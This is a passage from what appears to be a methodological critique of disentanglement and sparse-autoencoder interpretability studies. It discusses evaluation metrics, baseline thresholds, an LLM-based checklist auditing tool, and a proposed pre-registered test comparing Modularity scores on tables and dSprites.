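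Joshi and colleagues' advice to score a random representation is more reliable than their limit of 0.1 latents per sample, and following it requires almost no extra work. For correlated factors, they recommend R², the share of the factors' variance that a linear probe can explain from the latents. R² avoids MCC's false positives, but as they point out elsewhere in the paper, it can't tell separated latents from linear mixtures of the same factors, so it measures whether the latents contain information about the factors but not whether they are disentangled.

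Korznikov and colleagues set no threshold, so authors can describe almost any gap as substantial. The checklist could require the gap to exceed the minimum reliable difference that Chanin calculates from repeated scoring. It also takes the most compute. Each SAE took about 12 hours to train on one GPU, so the three baselines add about 36 GPU-hours per seed.

None of the three checklists requires a test on a second model or dataset, so a study could satisfy all of them and still have little external validity.

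Software can do some of the checking. *Make Mechanistic Interpretability Auditable* (2026) describes a tool that has a language model read a written explanation of a circuit and look for explicit evidence on each item of a checklist. Such a tool could detect a missing null control, but could not determine from the text alone whether the researchers ran a reported control properly.

### Turning an admitted threat into a test

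Roy and colleagues could use their admission about feature groups to test one of their main findings, that Modularity is lower on tables than on dSprites. They could check whether this holds regardless of which expert sorts the columns.

For each table, the researchers would recruit five subject experts who have not seen any scores and ask each to group the columns independently. They would calculate the average Modularity of that table's 15 networks under each expert's grouping, and subtract the average for random groups of the same sizes. They would make the same subtraction for dSprites.

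Five groupings for each of four tables can be combined in 5⁴ = 625 ways, but the researchers need to check only the combination with the highest average. To find that average, they take the highest of the five corrected scores for each table and average the four results. The claim fails if this average equals or exceeds the corrected score for dSprites. The researchers should write this rule down before they calculate anything.

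If the claim fails, they can still report how many of the 625 combinations put tables below dSprites. If it holds, they have addressed disagreement among these experts, but the pixels were still sorted by a calculation instead of by experts. To test whether that difference matters, they would need a separate comparison that uses one clustering algorithm for both kinds of data. If the gap between tables and dSprites disappeared, the finding would fail.
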